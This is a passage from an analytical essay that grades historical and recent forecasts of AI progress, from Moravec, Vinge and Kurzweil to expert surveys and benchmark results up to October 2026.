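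Vinge relied mainly on the steady growth of computer power, and cited Moravec. He also reported that participants at a 1992 workshop disagreed about how close computers were to the brain's power. Most thought computers would match it in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of it. Another suspected that single neurons compute much more than generally believed, in which case computers could be behind by a factor of ten billion.

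Vinge expected that if the singularity was not going to happen, hardware improvement would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design of such complex chips. This happened only in part. Processor clock speeds did stop rising quickly around 2005, but mainly because of heat, and manufacturers kept increasing total computing power by putting more processors on each chip.

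Vinge also admitted that developing the software would probably involve many false starts. In that case, he wrote, self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. The date when hardware matches the brain would then be the earliest likely date for machine intelligence, not the expected one. He did not explain how much time his forecast range allowed for such delays.

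### Kurzweil's forecasts of 1990 and 1999

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who had built reading machines for blind people, forecast in a 1990 book that a computer would beat the world chess champion. His 1993 column *The virtual book revisited* gives the predicted date as the end of the decade, while The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines* and his own later essays give 1998. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, so the forecast was right in either case. When Kurzweil wrote the book, the best program was rated about 2400 and the champion 2800, and the forecast depended on how many moves ahead faster computers could look.

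The same book contained a forecast for the Turing test, reprinted as *Passing the Turing Test*. Kurzweil expected people to argue for decades about whether a machine had passed, so he divided the process into four levels:

| Level | What computers can do | Kurzweil's date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arguably imitate people in narrow areas such as chess or diagnosis | 1990 | Already true, in his view |
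| 2 | Match or exceed people in many intelligent tasks, and be relied on for diagnosis and financial decisions | Around 2000 | Missed: funds used them to trade, but doctors still had to check their diagnoses |
| 3 | Arguably pass the full test, with much controversy over the method | First reports from 2000 to 2009 | Missed narrowly: the Goostman claim came in 2014 |
| 4 | Pass so clearly that no reasonable person familiar with the field disagrees | 2020 to 2070 | Open |

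Kurzweil also expected the first reports of success to come from tests with naive judges and very little time, and critics described the Goostman event in much the same way.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil was more precise and more optimistic, expecting computers to pass valid forms of the Turing test routinely by 2029. In 2002 he bet Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, that a machine would pass by that year. Their rules require three judges to interview each candidate for two hours, which makes the test much harder than Turing's version, with its five minutes of questioning. The bet was still open in October 2026.

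For the brain's computing power, Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. The result is 2 × 10¹⁶, or 20 million billion calculations a second. The Christian Science Monitor printed it as "20 billion", a million times too low. Published estimates available by 1999 therefore covered a wide range:

| Estimate | Basis | Operations a second |
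|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1970s | Switching operations | 10¹² |
| Moravec, 1988 | Retina, scaled by number of neurons | 10¹³ |
| Moravec, 1997 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10¹⁴ |
| Sandberg, 1998 | Signals between columns of cells | 10¹⁶ |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Calculations at each connection | 2 × 10¹⁶ |

The highest estimate is 20,000 times the lowest. At one doubling every 18 months, that is a difference of about 21 years in the forecast date.

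Kurzweil expected supercomputers to reach his figure of 20 million billion operations a second by 2009. He expected a desktop computer costing about $4,000 in 1999 prices, or $6,000 in 2019 prices, to reach it by 2019. Both forecasts failed. No supercomputer exceeded that speed on the standard test until 2013. The blog post *Kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019) checked the desktop forecast against an Apple computer that cost over $10,000 and performed 11 trillion operations a second, which was about 1,800 times too slow. Graphics cards would be a fairer comparison, since a card costing about $1,200 could do about 100 trillion low-precision operations a second. Five of them, for about $6,000, would still have been about forty times too slow.

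Kurzweil went wrong mainly because he expected improvement to keep accelerating, which he called the law of accelerating returns. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, he accepted that silicon chips would reach their limits by about 2020, but was sure that another technology would take over "without missing a beat". He argued that this had happened before, for example when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. But a few past replacements don't guarantee that the next will come on time. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu found in 2022 that the computing power of graphics processors per dollar had doubled about every two and a half years since 2006. That growth is still exponential, but much slower than the yearly doubling of the late 1990s.

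### How assessors graded the 1999 book

The 1999 book also contains long lists of forecasts for 2009 and 2019, many of them about gadgets, schools or medicine rather than AI. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), he counted 147 forecasts for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86 per cent. In an earlier self-assessment, reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he placed 102 of 108 forecasts in those groups, or 94 per cent.

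Stuart Armstrong organised an independent check of Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009. According to *Assessing Kurzweil*, he divided them into 172 statements and recruited volunteers online to rate them. Eighteen people offered to help and nine did, each working through the statements in a different random order. They rated 42 per cent true or weakly true, less than half of Kurzweil's own score. A second group rated 30 per cent true and 57 per cent false.

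Part of the gap comes from how the assessors read vague sentences. Kurzweil wrote that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He counted this as correct because people carried phones in their pockets and wore music players on their sleeves. He also counted music players and cameras as portable computers, which helped his forecast that most portable computers would have no keyboard. In an online comment on *Assessing Kurzweil*, one reader pointed out that "X is Y" can mean that X is always, usually or only sometimes Y. A forecaster will tend to choose the meaning that is easiest to satisfy.

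Kurzweil was also lenient about dates. He called some forecasts "essentially correct", arguing that they were only a few years from coming true and that he had made forecasts for decades rather than single years. But the book gives the year as 2009, and anyone planning from it would have relied on that date. He had a better case against critics who listed a few failures and ignored his other forecasts. The volunteers avoided this problem by grading the whole list.

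Forecasts for twenty years ahead did much worse than those for ten. In 2020, 34 volunteers graded 105 statements about 2019, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the results:

| Grade | Share of assessments |
|---|---|
| True | 12% |
| Weakly true | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 10% |
| Weakly false | 15% |
| False | 52% |

The shares add up to 101 per cent because of rounding. Several of the clearest failures were forecasts about virtual reality, such as the forecast that phone calls would include three-dimensional images so convincing that people could not tell whether the other person was in the room. Kurzweil's forecasts that most meetings and most teaching would take place remotely were false in 2019 but became true for a time in 2020 because of the pandemic. The technology had been available for years, but most people had preferred to meet in person.

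Armstrong considered the score for 2009 good for a ten-year forecast and suspected that most people would have done much worse for 2019, but there was no comparison group to test this. Luu's *Futurist predictions* gives the physicist Michio Kaku an accuracy of only 3 per cent, but a different assessor chose and graded those forecasts. A score for the whole list is also weak evidence of Kurzweil's judgement of AI, because one good idea about portable computers could produce many correct statements.

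### Did hardware set the pace?

Moravec began his argument for the importance of hardware with the history of AI. Between 1960 and 1990, computers became about 100,000 times more powerful, but AI programs still ran at around 1 MIPS. Researchers started with some of the largest computers in the world and later moved to cheaper ones, so the improvement went into lower costs and more users. From 1990, the power available to each program doubled every year. Moravec attributed progress in automated driving and in speech and handwriting recognition to this growth. If he was right, progress had been slow for three decades while AI programs had the same amount of computing power, and this did not show that it would be slow for the next three.

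In the peer commentary, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether this meant that the field should dismiss most of its researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec worked out an example in which a thousand researchers with ordinary computers would have enough power for human-level AI in year 20, while ten researchers with the same total budget would have it in year 14. He doubted, though, that so few people could make all the discoveries in time. Hanson replied that if any number of researchers could work at once without problems, the best plan would be to stop all research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

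Hanson also questioned the choice of examples. Researchers had long avoided vision and speech because they knew these fields needed fast computers. They had chosen other fields, such as common-sense reasoning, where programs seemed to lack knowledge rather than speed. He saw no reason why faster computers should bring progress in those fields.

Later results suggest that methods matter. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, a chess program on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, about a ten-thousandth of the number Moravec gave for Deep Blue. OpenAI found that the computation needed to train a network to AlexNet's accuracy fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. Supercomputers passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power in 2005, but nothing like human intelligence appeared that year. Researchers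 did not yet have ways to train very deep networks, or the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's large language models.

There is also strong evidence that scale matters. The researcher Richard Sutton argued in 2019 that, over seventy years, general methods that used more computing power had repeatedly beaten methods based on human knowledge of the problem. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that, over a very wide range, a language model's error in predicting text fell by about 11 per cent each time the computation used to train it increased tenfold. Before paying for a larger model, companies could therefore expect it to predict text better, but they could not tell which new abilities it would have.

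In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods had halved the computation needed for a given quality of language model about every eight months since 2012, but that increased computation had contributed even more to overall progress. The two causes are hard to separate because a main advantage of the transformer is that it makes good use of very large computers.

Language models are also a counterexample to Hanson's point about knowledge, because a program that learns from text can use computing power to acquire knowledge. Faster machines therefore helped even in fields that had seemed to lack only knowledge. This learning also required a huge amount of digital text, which Moravec's calculation did not include.

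His calculation also left out the computation needed for learning. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B performs about 810 billion operations for each word or part of a word, so producing ten a second takes about 8 trillion operations a second, less than a tenth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. Training the model took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. A computer with exactly the power Moravec thought necessary could run the model, if it had enough memory, but would have needed 12,000 years to train it. Even his factory computer, a thousand times as powerful, would have needed 12 years.

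Moravec was therefore right that AI in 1990 needed far more computing power, and McCarthy was wrong to think the machines of the 1970s were powerful enough. But the brain's speed was not the threshold at which intelligence would appear. Moravec also doubted that neural networks were the best way for robots to learn, and preferred methods designed for particular situations.

### General AI in October 2026

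Several of these forecasts fall due between 2028 and 2030, so their success depends on systems that exist now or will soon. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of software task it completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A later correction reduced the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that the tasks it uses cannot reliably measure longer horizons. These are large gains, but a system that fails half of such tasks would need close supervision.

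Evidence about research is more mixed. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days under human direction. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in over half of its successful tasks of four to eight hours. That same month, Anthropic said Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, but these figures came from ratings by Anthropic's own models. In an independent test by Kirgis and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), AI agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the scientists who had posed the questions rejected both results.

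AI has improved extremely quickly at solving unfamiliar puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5 per cent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory of the game. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other models. It also said it was not claiming that Astra was artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for human-level AI.

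Automation of physical work has advanced less. Driverless taxis carry passengers in a number of cities, but no robot can take over the varied work of a cleaner or a plumber. Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape that computers were slowly flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. In 1997 he expected the water to cover the peaks within another half century, so the forecast runs until about 2047. But he also hoped that a large robot industry would drive progress towards general intelligence, and so far software that works with text and code has contributed more to that progress.

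The evidence so far does not show that human-level AI has arrived, but people disagree about this, partly because they define it differently. In September 2026 the Spanish newspaper *Expansión* published an article headed "AGI has arrived", in which the psychologist Gary Marcus disputed that Astra qualified. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its experts about a demanding standard, a system better than 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and no current system meets it. Current systems come closer to handling the full range of intellectual work an ordinary adult can do, because the best of them far exceed most people in mathematics and programming. But they still need people to correct them during long tasks, and nobody has shown that one can take over a wide variety of ordinary office jobs without such help.

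| Forecast | Due | Grade in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988: 10 trillion operations a second for $10 million | Before 2010 | Met by 2004 |
| Moravec, 1988: the same speed for $1,000 | 2030 | Met by 2020 |
| Moravec, 1988: "human equivalence", if he meant intelligence | 2028 | Open |
| Moravec, 1997: brain-level hardware in cheap machines | Before 2030 | Met for speed on parallel work; open for memory, but very unlikely |
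| Moravec, 1997: machines equal people in every ability | About 2047 | Open |
| Vinge, 1993: superhuman intelligence within thirty years | March 2023 | Missed |
| Vinge, 1993: superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 1990: a computer beats the chess champion | 1998 or 2000 | Met in 1997 |
| Kurzweil, 1999: a brain-level supercomputer | 2009 | Missed by about four years |
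| Kurzweil, 1999: a brain-level desktop computer | 2019 | Missed |
| Kurzweil, 1999: computers pass valid Turing tests | 2029 | Open; programs have passed short versions |

Vinge's claim about the "technological means" is missing from the table because it is almost impossible to check. If someone builds a superhuman machine in 2028, his supporters could argue that the necessary computers already existed in 2023.

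Current forecasters differ widely on whether the remaining dates are realistic. According to The Decoder, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that an AI system had a roughly 60 per cent chance of building its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. That could begin the process Vinge described within his range of dates. In July 2026, the estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median of 2050 for their stricter standard, assuming that a system meets it this century. The institute warned that recent test results suggest its typical expert substantially underestimates the pace of progress.

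## What the forecasts have in common and where they differ

By October 2026 most of the deadlines in the nine cases have passed. The table takes one main claim from each case, and two from the last. The final column gives the actual wait divided by the wait the forecaster expected, so 4 means the achievement took four times as long as forecast.

| Forecast | Claim | Success criterion | Due | Outcome | Ratio |
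|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Computers play the imitation game well | Average interrogators are right at most 70% of the time after five minutes | About 2000 | Missed; met in 2023–2025 | 1.5 |
| Dostert, 1954 | Machines translate in important fields of several languages | Useful translations without human help | 1959 at the latest | Missed; met about 2006 | 10 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer is the world's chess champion | It beats the best human player in a match | 1967 | Missed; met in 1997 | 4 |
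| US Navy, 1958 | A perceptron reads and writes | One machine does both | About 1959 | Missed; neural networks did both by about 2020 | Over 60 |
| Minsky, 1967 | The problem of AI is "substantially solved" | Few "compartments of intellect" remain beyond machines | 1992–1997 | Missed; not clearly met by 2026 | At least 2 |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Digital computers are near their limit | No major advance on varied images or ordinary language | None | Wrong for images by 2012, for language in the 2020s | None |
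| Lighthill, 1973 | No general system learns and handles a large body of knowledge | No such system exists | End of the century | Right | None |
| Fifth Generation, 1981 | Computers reason quickly and translate | 100 million inferences a second; 90% of the work of Japanese–English translation | About 1991 | Speed met by 1992; translation missed | About 1 for speed |
| Moravec, 1988 | Cheap computers become very fast | 10 trillion operations a second for $1,000 | 2030 | Met in 2020 | 0.8 |
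| Vinge, 1993 | People create superhuman intelligence | It exists and drives rapid further progress | 2023 | Missed | At least 1.1 |

Dreyfus and Lighthill have no ratio because they forecast that something would not happen. The Navy's ratio is very high mainly because the Navy forecast a wait of only a year. A forecast event that happens ten years late has a ratio of 11 if it was expected in one year, but 1.2 if it was expected in fifty.

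The ratio also changes with the reading of the success criterion:

| Forecast | Easiest reading | Harder reading | Strictest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Goostman's result, 2014: 1.3 | GPT-4 with one interrogator and one witness, 2023: 1.5 | Three-player game, 2025: 1.5 |
| Simon and Newell on chess | A program beats a grandmaster in a tournament, 1988: 3.1 | A program beats the champion in a match, 1997: 4 | A program holds the official title: never |
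| Simon and Newell on a theorem | A new lemma, with human help, 1966: 0.9 | A proof of a known open problem, 1996: 3.9 | A program finds and proves an important theorem: no settled case, so at least 6.9 |
| Dostert on translation | The Euratom system, 1963: 1.8 | Canadian weather forecasts, 1977: 4.6 | Free translation of many languages, 2006: 10 |

Turing's ratio changes little between readings of his forecast, because he stated a percentage, a time limit and a type of interrogator. Dostert's is nearly six times as high on the strictest reading as on the easiest, and Simon and Newell's theorem can be slightly early or many decades late, depending on the reading. Any single figure for how wrong the early forecasters were therefore depends on the checker's choices as well as the forecasters' judgement.

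### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox is that a computer needs little computation for some kinds of reasoning that people find difficult, but an enormous amount for seeing, grasping and walking. People tend to assume instead that a task they find hard must be hard for a machine. Moravec pointed out in his 1988 book that programs could play draughts like an adult but could not perceive and move like a one-year-old. He argued that evolution has been refining perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, and abstract reasoning for a very short time. People therefore do the older tasks without noticing how much work their brains are doing.

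The paradox explains much of the early optimism, including the Dartmouth proposal's about language, Rosenblatt's about face recognition and the RAND panel's about household robots. It also fits Cyc, since Lenat's team spent decades entering facts that every child knows.

Moravec's explanation fits the other cases less well. Chess is difficult for people, and computers soon played it passably, but they took forty years to reach the champion's level. Language evolved recently, so by his reasoning it should have been fairly easy for machines, yet open-ended conversation came decades after competent chess.

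Experts were still misjudging which tasks would be harder to automate in 2016, when the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 AI scientists when machines would be able to do various tasks. Scott Alexander reports in *Through a Glass Darkly* that their median answer was 2021 or 2022 for folding laundry as well as the best people, and 2066 for proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal. By 2026, AI systems had proved new theorems, though not necessarily of that standard, and household robots were still not in wide use.

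### Other causes of error

Several forecasters took a single achievement as a sign of general intelligence. Muehlhauser quotes Feigenbaum and McCorduck's account of the young AI scientists of the 1950s and 1960s, who believed that whoever understood great chess playing would understand the core of human thought. Feigenbaum and McCorduck objected that some brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional. The RAND panel's forecast of a machine with a high IQ rested on a similar assumption. An IQ test is informative about people because those who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others, but a program can be excellent at one and useless at the rest. This mistake explains why people expected so much from a chess champion, though not why the champion arrived thirty years later than forecast.

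Success on small problems misled more of the forecasters. The Georgetown program had 250 words, the Logic Theorist proved some of the easiest theorems in its book, and the simulated perceptron told left from right. In each case, the difficulty grew much faster than the size of the problem. Muehlhauser also cites the computer designer Danny Hillis, who visited MIT's AI laboratory as a new student in 1974 and found it growing explosively. When he joined a few years later, he recalled, "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that."

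Methods that succeed on small problems sometimes go on to succeed on large ones, as backpropagation did after starting with exclusive-or. To judge whether a method will scale, it helps to know how the computation it needs and its error change as the problem grows, but nobody had measured this for the programs of the 1950s. Early success on small problems also can't explain Turing's forecasts, because he had no working program.

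The sceptics typically mistook the limits of one method for the limits of all machines. Bar-Hillel saw that nobody could write down everything a translator knows, and Dreyfus saw that explicit rules handle ambiguity badly. Minsky and Papert's theorems about networks with one trainable layer were correct. But all four went on to doubt machines or networks to which their best arguments did not apply. Lenat, though an optimist, shared Bar-Hillel's assumption that people would have to write a machine's knowledge by hand, and he missed his predicted date because of it. ALPAC avoided the mistake by considering only existing systems and the near future.

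### Optimists, sceptics and verdicts by the same test

The optimists did badly on forecasts with deadlines, judged by whether the event had happened in time. Apart from Kurzweil's forecast about chess, their clear successes concerned the speed of hardware or uses of computers that needed only stored records and fixed rules. Sceptics who set a time limit did well. Lighthill was right about general systems before 2000, ALPAC was right about the years after 1966, and David Levy won his ten-year chess bet. Sceptics who set no limit did about as badly as the optimists. Levy is in both groups, because he also wrote, without a time limit, that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction.

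However, sceptical forecasts with a time limit were easy to get right. Someone who predicted at the start of every decade from the 1950s to the 2010s that human-level AI would not arrive within ten years would have been right all seven times, without knowing anything about computers. Sceptics deserve credit for more specific claims, such as Dreyfus's ranking of tasks by difficulty or Boden's expectation that expert systems would spread but stay narrow.

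Assessments of current progress were the most accurate group. Shannon, ALPAC and Lighthill all described the state of the field more or less correctly. Their task was the easiest, since they could inspect existing programs, and their assessments soon went out of date. Dreyfus's statement that no program could play even amateur chess, for example, was true when he wrote it but false two years later.

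### Reasons and conditions

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) distinguish grind from insight. Grind is work that people already know how to do and can finish with enough effort and money, and managers can often estimate how long it will take. Insight means finding an idea that nobody has yet. Mathematicians seldom predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem about prime numbers, because they know they cannot tell.

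The ratios in the first table largely follow this distinction. Moravec's forecast of computer speeds and the Fifth Generation's forecast of its inference rate depended on engineers continuing what they were doing, and both have ratios of about 1 or less. The forecasts with ratios of 1.5 or more depended on methods that did not exist. McCarthy had made the same distinction in advance for the Fifth Generation.

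Armstrong and colleagues concluded from their five case studies that predictions based on a model did better than those based on an expert's intuition. *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (Muehlhauser, 2015) cites Mullins's larger review of technology forecasts, which suggests that extending measured trends works better than asking experts. But a model helps only if it covers what is being forecast. Turing estimated storage well but still got the date for the imitation game wrong. Muehlhauser put very little weight on hardware trends as a guide to human-level AI, partly because most AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck.

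Armstrong and Sotala propose testing a trend whose cause is unknown by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the trend would have survived. The steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip passes, since it seems to need little more than a market economy and no great catastrophe. Armstrong and colleagues found that Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns fails the test in its broad form, which covers evolution as well as technology. A meteor could have delayed complex life by millions of years, and Europe might have industrialised later if it had had little coal. Either change would have shifted the dates that the law is supposed to explain.

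The Dartmouth proposal and Good's 1959 estimate both came with conditions, which made them harder to refute but no more accurate about the date. McCarthy's request for "1.7 Einsteins" was more useful because he named what was missing.

### The collected predictions

Nine famous cases are a poor sample, partly because some are famous because they failed. Armstrong and Sotala used a larger collection of 257 predictions about AI, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had assembled for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Of these predictions, 95 gave dates. Armstrong reduced each dated prediction to a single year for human-level AI, taking the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range.

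Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common, and Armstrong and colleagues later gave the standard deviation, a measure of spread, as 26 years even without the dates after 2100. Of the 95 predictions, 34 placed human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death, and found little support for it. Among 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

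Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that the predictions of 62 experts looked the same as those of 33 non-experts, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each forecaster arrived at a date, in which "expert authority" was one of eight entries. Good, Moravec, Kurzweil and Brooks therefore appeared in both groups, and the journalist Brad Darrach counted as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

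Armstrong then compared four groups using an edited version of the data. AGI researchers are those who work specifically on general intelligence.

| Group | AI expected in 10–25 years | AI expected in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, though each is small. People probably choose to work on general AI partly because they think it is achievable soon, so the early dates they forecast may reflect who enters the field rather than what they know.

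The edited data came from AI Impacts, a research project that Grace belonged to. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes how researchers removed duplicates, survey averages and statements that were not about general AI, and added some predictions, for a total of 65. They also replaced the midpoint rule, under which "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could count as forecasts fifty years apart, although the speakers probably meant much the same thing.

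In the new version, the median prediction was 30 years ahead, and predictions made before and after 2000 looked about equally far ahead. All six made before 1980 looked less than 30 years ahead. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability that all six would is (½)⁶, or about 1.6 per cent, so the early forecasters do seem to have been unusually optimistic. But this calculation treats the six predictions as independent, and some early researchers knew one another's views. Michie's 1972 survey had about ten times as many respondents, and its median was at least as far ahead as those of most modern surveys.

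AI Impacts also found that people who make public statements give dates roughly ten years earlier than similar people who answer surveys, as one would expect if optimists are more likely to publish.

Muehlhauser objects that even the cleaned collection is small and clustered. Five of the 65 forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who met in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that one man, Alexander Kruel, conducted in 2011 and 2012. Together these make up about 70 per cent of the total. The people who searched for predictions were working with MIRI, one of whose founders belonged to the futurist group, and they collected what they could easily find. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites a count of around 1,300 public predictions by 2018, including survey answers, so the collection is a small and unrepresentative part of the predictions people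 have made.

### Always twenty years away

A popular joke is that human-level AI has always been twenty years away. Alexander gives a thirty-year version, called Platt's law after the writer Charles Platt, and explains that thirty years is appealing because it is close enough to interest listeners and far enough away that nobody will hold the forecaster to it.

The collected predictions only weakly support the joke. About a third were for 16 to 25 years ahead. In the edited data, a similar share fell in the wider range of 10 to 25 years, so the predictions look less clustered. Good's predicted dates also did not stay a constant number of years ahead.

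A better test is to ask the same question again, as Grace did in 2022 when she repeated her 2016 survey's wording for 32 milestones, such as writing a school essay or assembling a Lego set. Every date would have moved six years later if the experts had always put the milestones the same number of years away, and none would have moved if they had kept to their original dates. Alexander calculated a median shift of three years, halfway between the two. The wording also mattered a great deal. In 2016 the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061, but for every occupation it was 2138. Many respondents probably had no settled opinion and gave a number that sounded reasonable.

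Sound reasoning can also produce forecasts that stay the same number of years away, however, as AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out. Suppose AI needs one new idea, and the chance of someone finding it is 3.4 per cent every year. The chance that nobody has found it after 20 years is 0.966²⁰, or about one half. A forecaster who believes this should say "twenty years" in 1960, and again in 1980 if nobody has found the idea. But the chance of sixty years without success is only one in eight, so by 2020 this forecaster should have suspected that the yearly chance had been lower than 3.4 per cent.

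### Does past over-optimism count against present forecasts?

Many people conclude from this history that today's predicted dates for thinking machines are probably too early, because researchers have been predicting them too early since the 1950s. The dates in the nine cases are evidence for this. Overconfidence was also common outside AI. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reports that a later panel of eight experts judged about 45 per cent of these forecasts accurate. Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected 90 to 95 per cent, though their wording is not entirely clear.

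Armstrong and Sotala gave the argument a statistical form. They found that 15 predictions that had already failed had about the same time horizons as the rest of the collection, and inferred that recent predictions probably suffer from the same errors. AI Impacts showed that this does not follow, because many long forecasts are not yet due, so the known failures are mostly short ones. Suppose forecasters in 1980, 1990 and 2000 all divide their predictions equally between 10, 20 and 30 years ahead, and someone checks at the end of 2010. All three ten-year forecasts have failed, but only two of the twenty-year ones and one of the thirty-year ones. Half the failures are ten-year forecasts, although only a third of all the predictions were.

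The argument also holds only if forecasters have kept making the same mistake. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from earlier failures. Researchers embarrassed by overly optimistic forecasts may become too cautious in later ones.

Some recent forecasts expected slower progress than occurred. When Alexander graded Grace's surveys, he found that the experts surveyed in 2016 had placed six milestones too early and six too late. In the 2022 survey, nine milestones arrived before their median dates and none after. The 2022 result looks worse than it is, because Alexander was writing before 2024, the earliest median date, so no milestone could yet be late. The same kind of selection affects Armstrong and Sotala's comparison, but in the opposite direction.

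The experts' confidence is better evidence, because they had given eight of the nine achievements less than a 10 per cent chance of coming so early. A well-calibrated group forecasting 32 milestones should expect at most about three such surprises. Some of the eight had happened before the survey, which may have confused the respondents, but ChatGPT achieved five of them about three months after it. The experts' median dates for those five were four to ten years away. Because one program achieved all five, these mistakes are not independent.

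Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed a more recent survey in which 421 people forecast results for the end of 2025:

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
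| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, professional computer security contests | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Although half of these forecasters expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, they underestimated revenue by nearly half. An outdated starting figure explains only part of the error. They were too optimistic about software repairs, but flaws in the benchmark may explain some of that error. According to The Decoder, OpenAI checked 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found in 2026 that at least 59 per cent of those 138 had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those roughly 82 problems make up 16 per cent of the whole set, so 81 per cent may have been close to the highest legitimate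 score. However, these were forecasts for one year, and success at them is weak evidence of skill at predicting dates decades away.

Individual forecasters have also moved their dates closer. In 2018 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, gave a 30 per cent chance of machines matching human intelligence by 2040. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Eli Lifland interprets this as a median of about 2070. A few years later, Alexander quoted Kokotajlo describing himself as already expecting AI soon.

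A fixed correction for optimism would have made some of these forecasts less accurate. In 2016, experts expected a machine to write a good school history essay in 2023, and Alexander judged that one did so that year. Multiplying their seven-year wait by 4, the ratio of actual to predicted time for Simon and Newell's chess forecast, would have moved the date to 2044. Alexander warns against such one-sided adjustments because people usually notice the bias of those who disagree with them and overlook their own.

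Adjusting current forecasts by past errors also gives very different dates depending on which past case is used. The Metaculus estimate of October 2032 was a little over six years away in July 2026. Simon and Newell's ratio would move it to 2051, Turing's to late 2035 and Moravec's to 2031. Simon and Newell's case is the right model only if general AI still depends on ideas that nobody has had, and Moravec's only if more computing power and engineering are enough.
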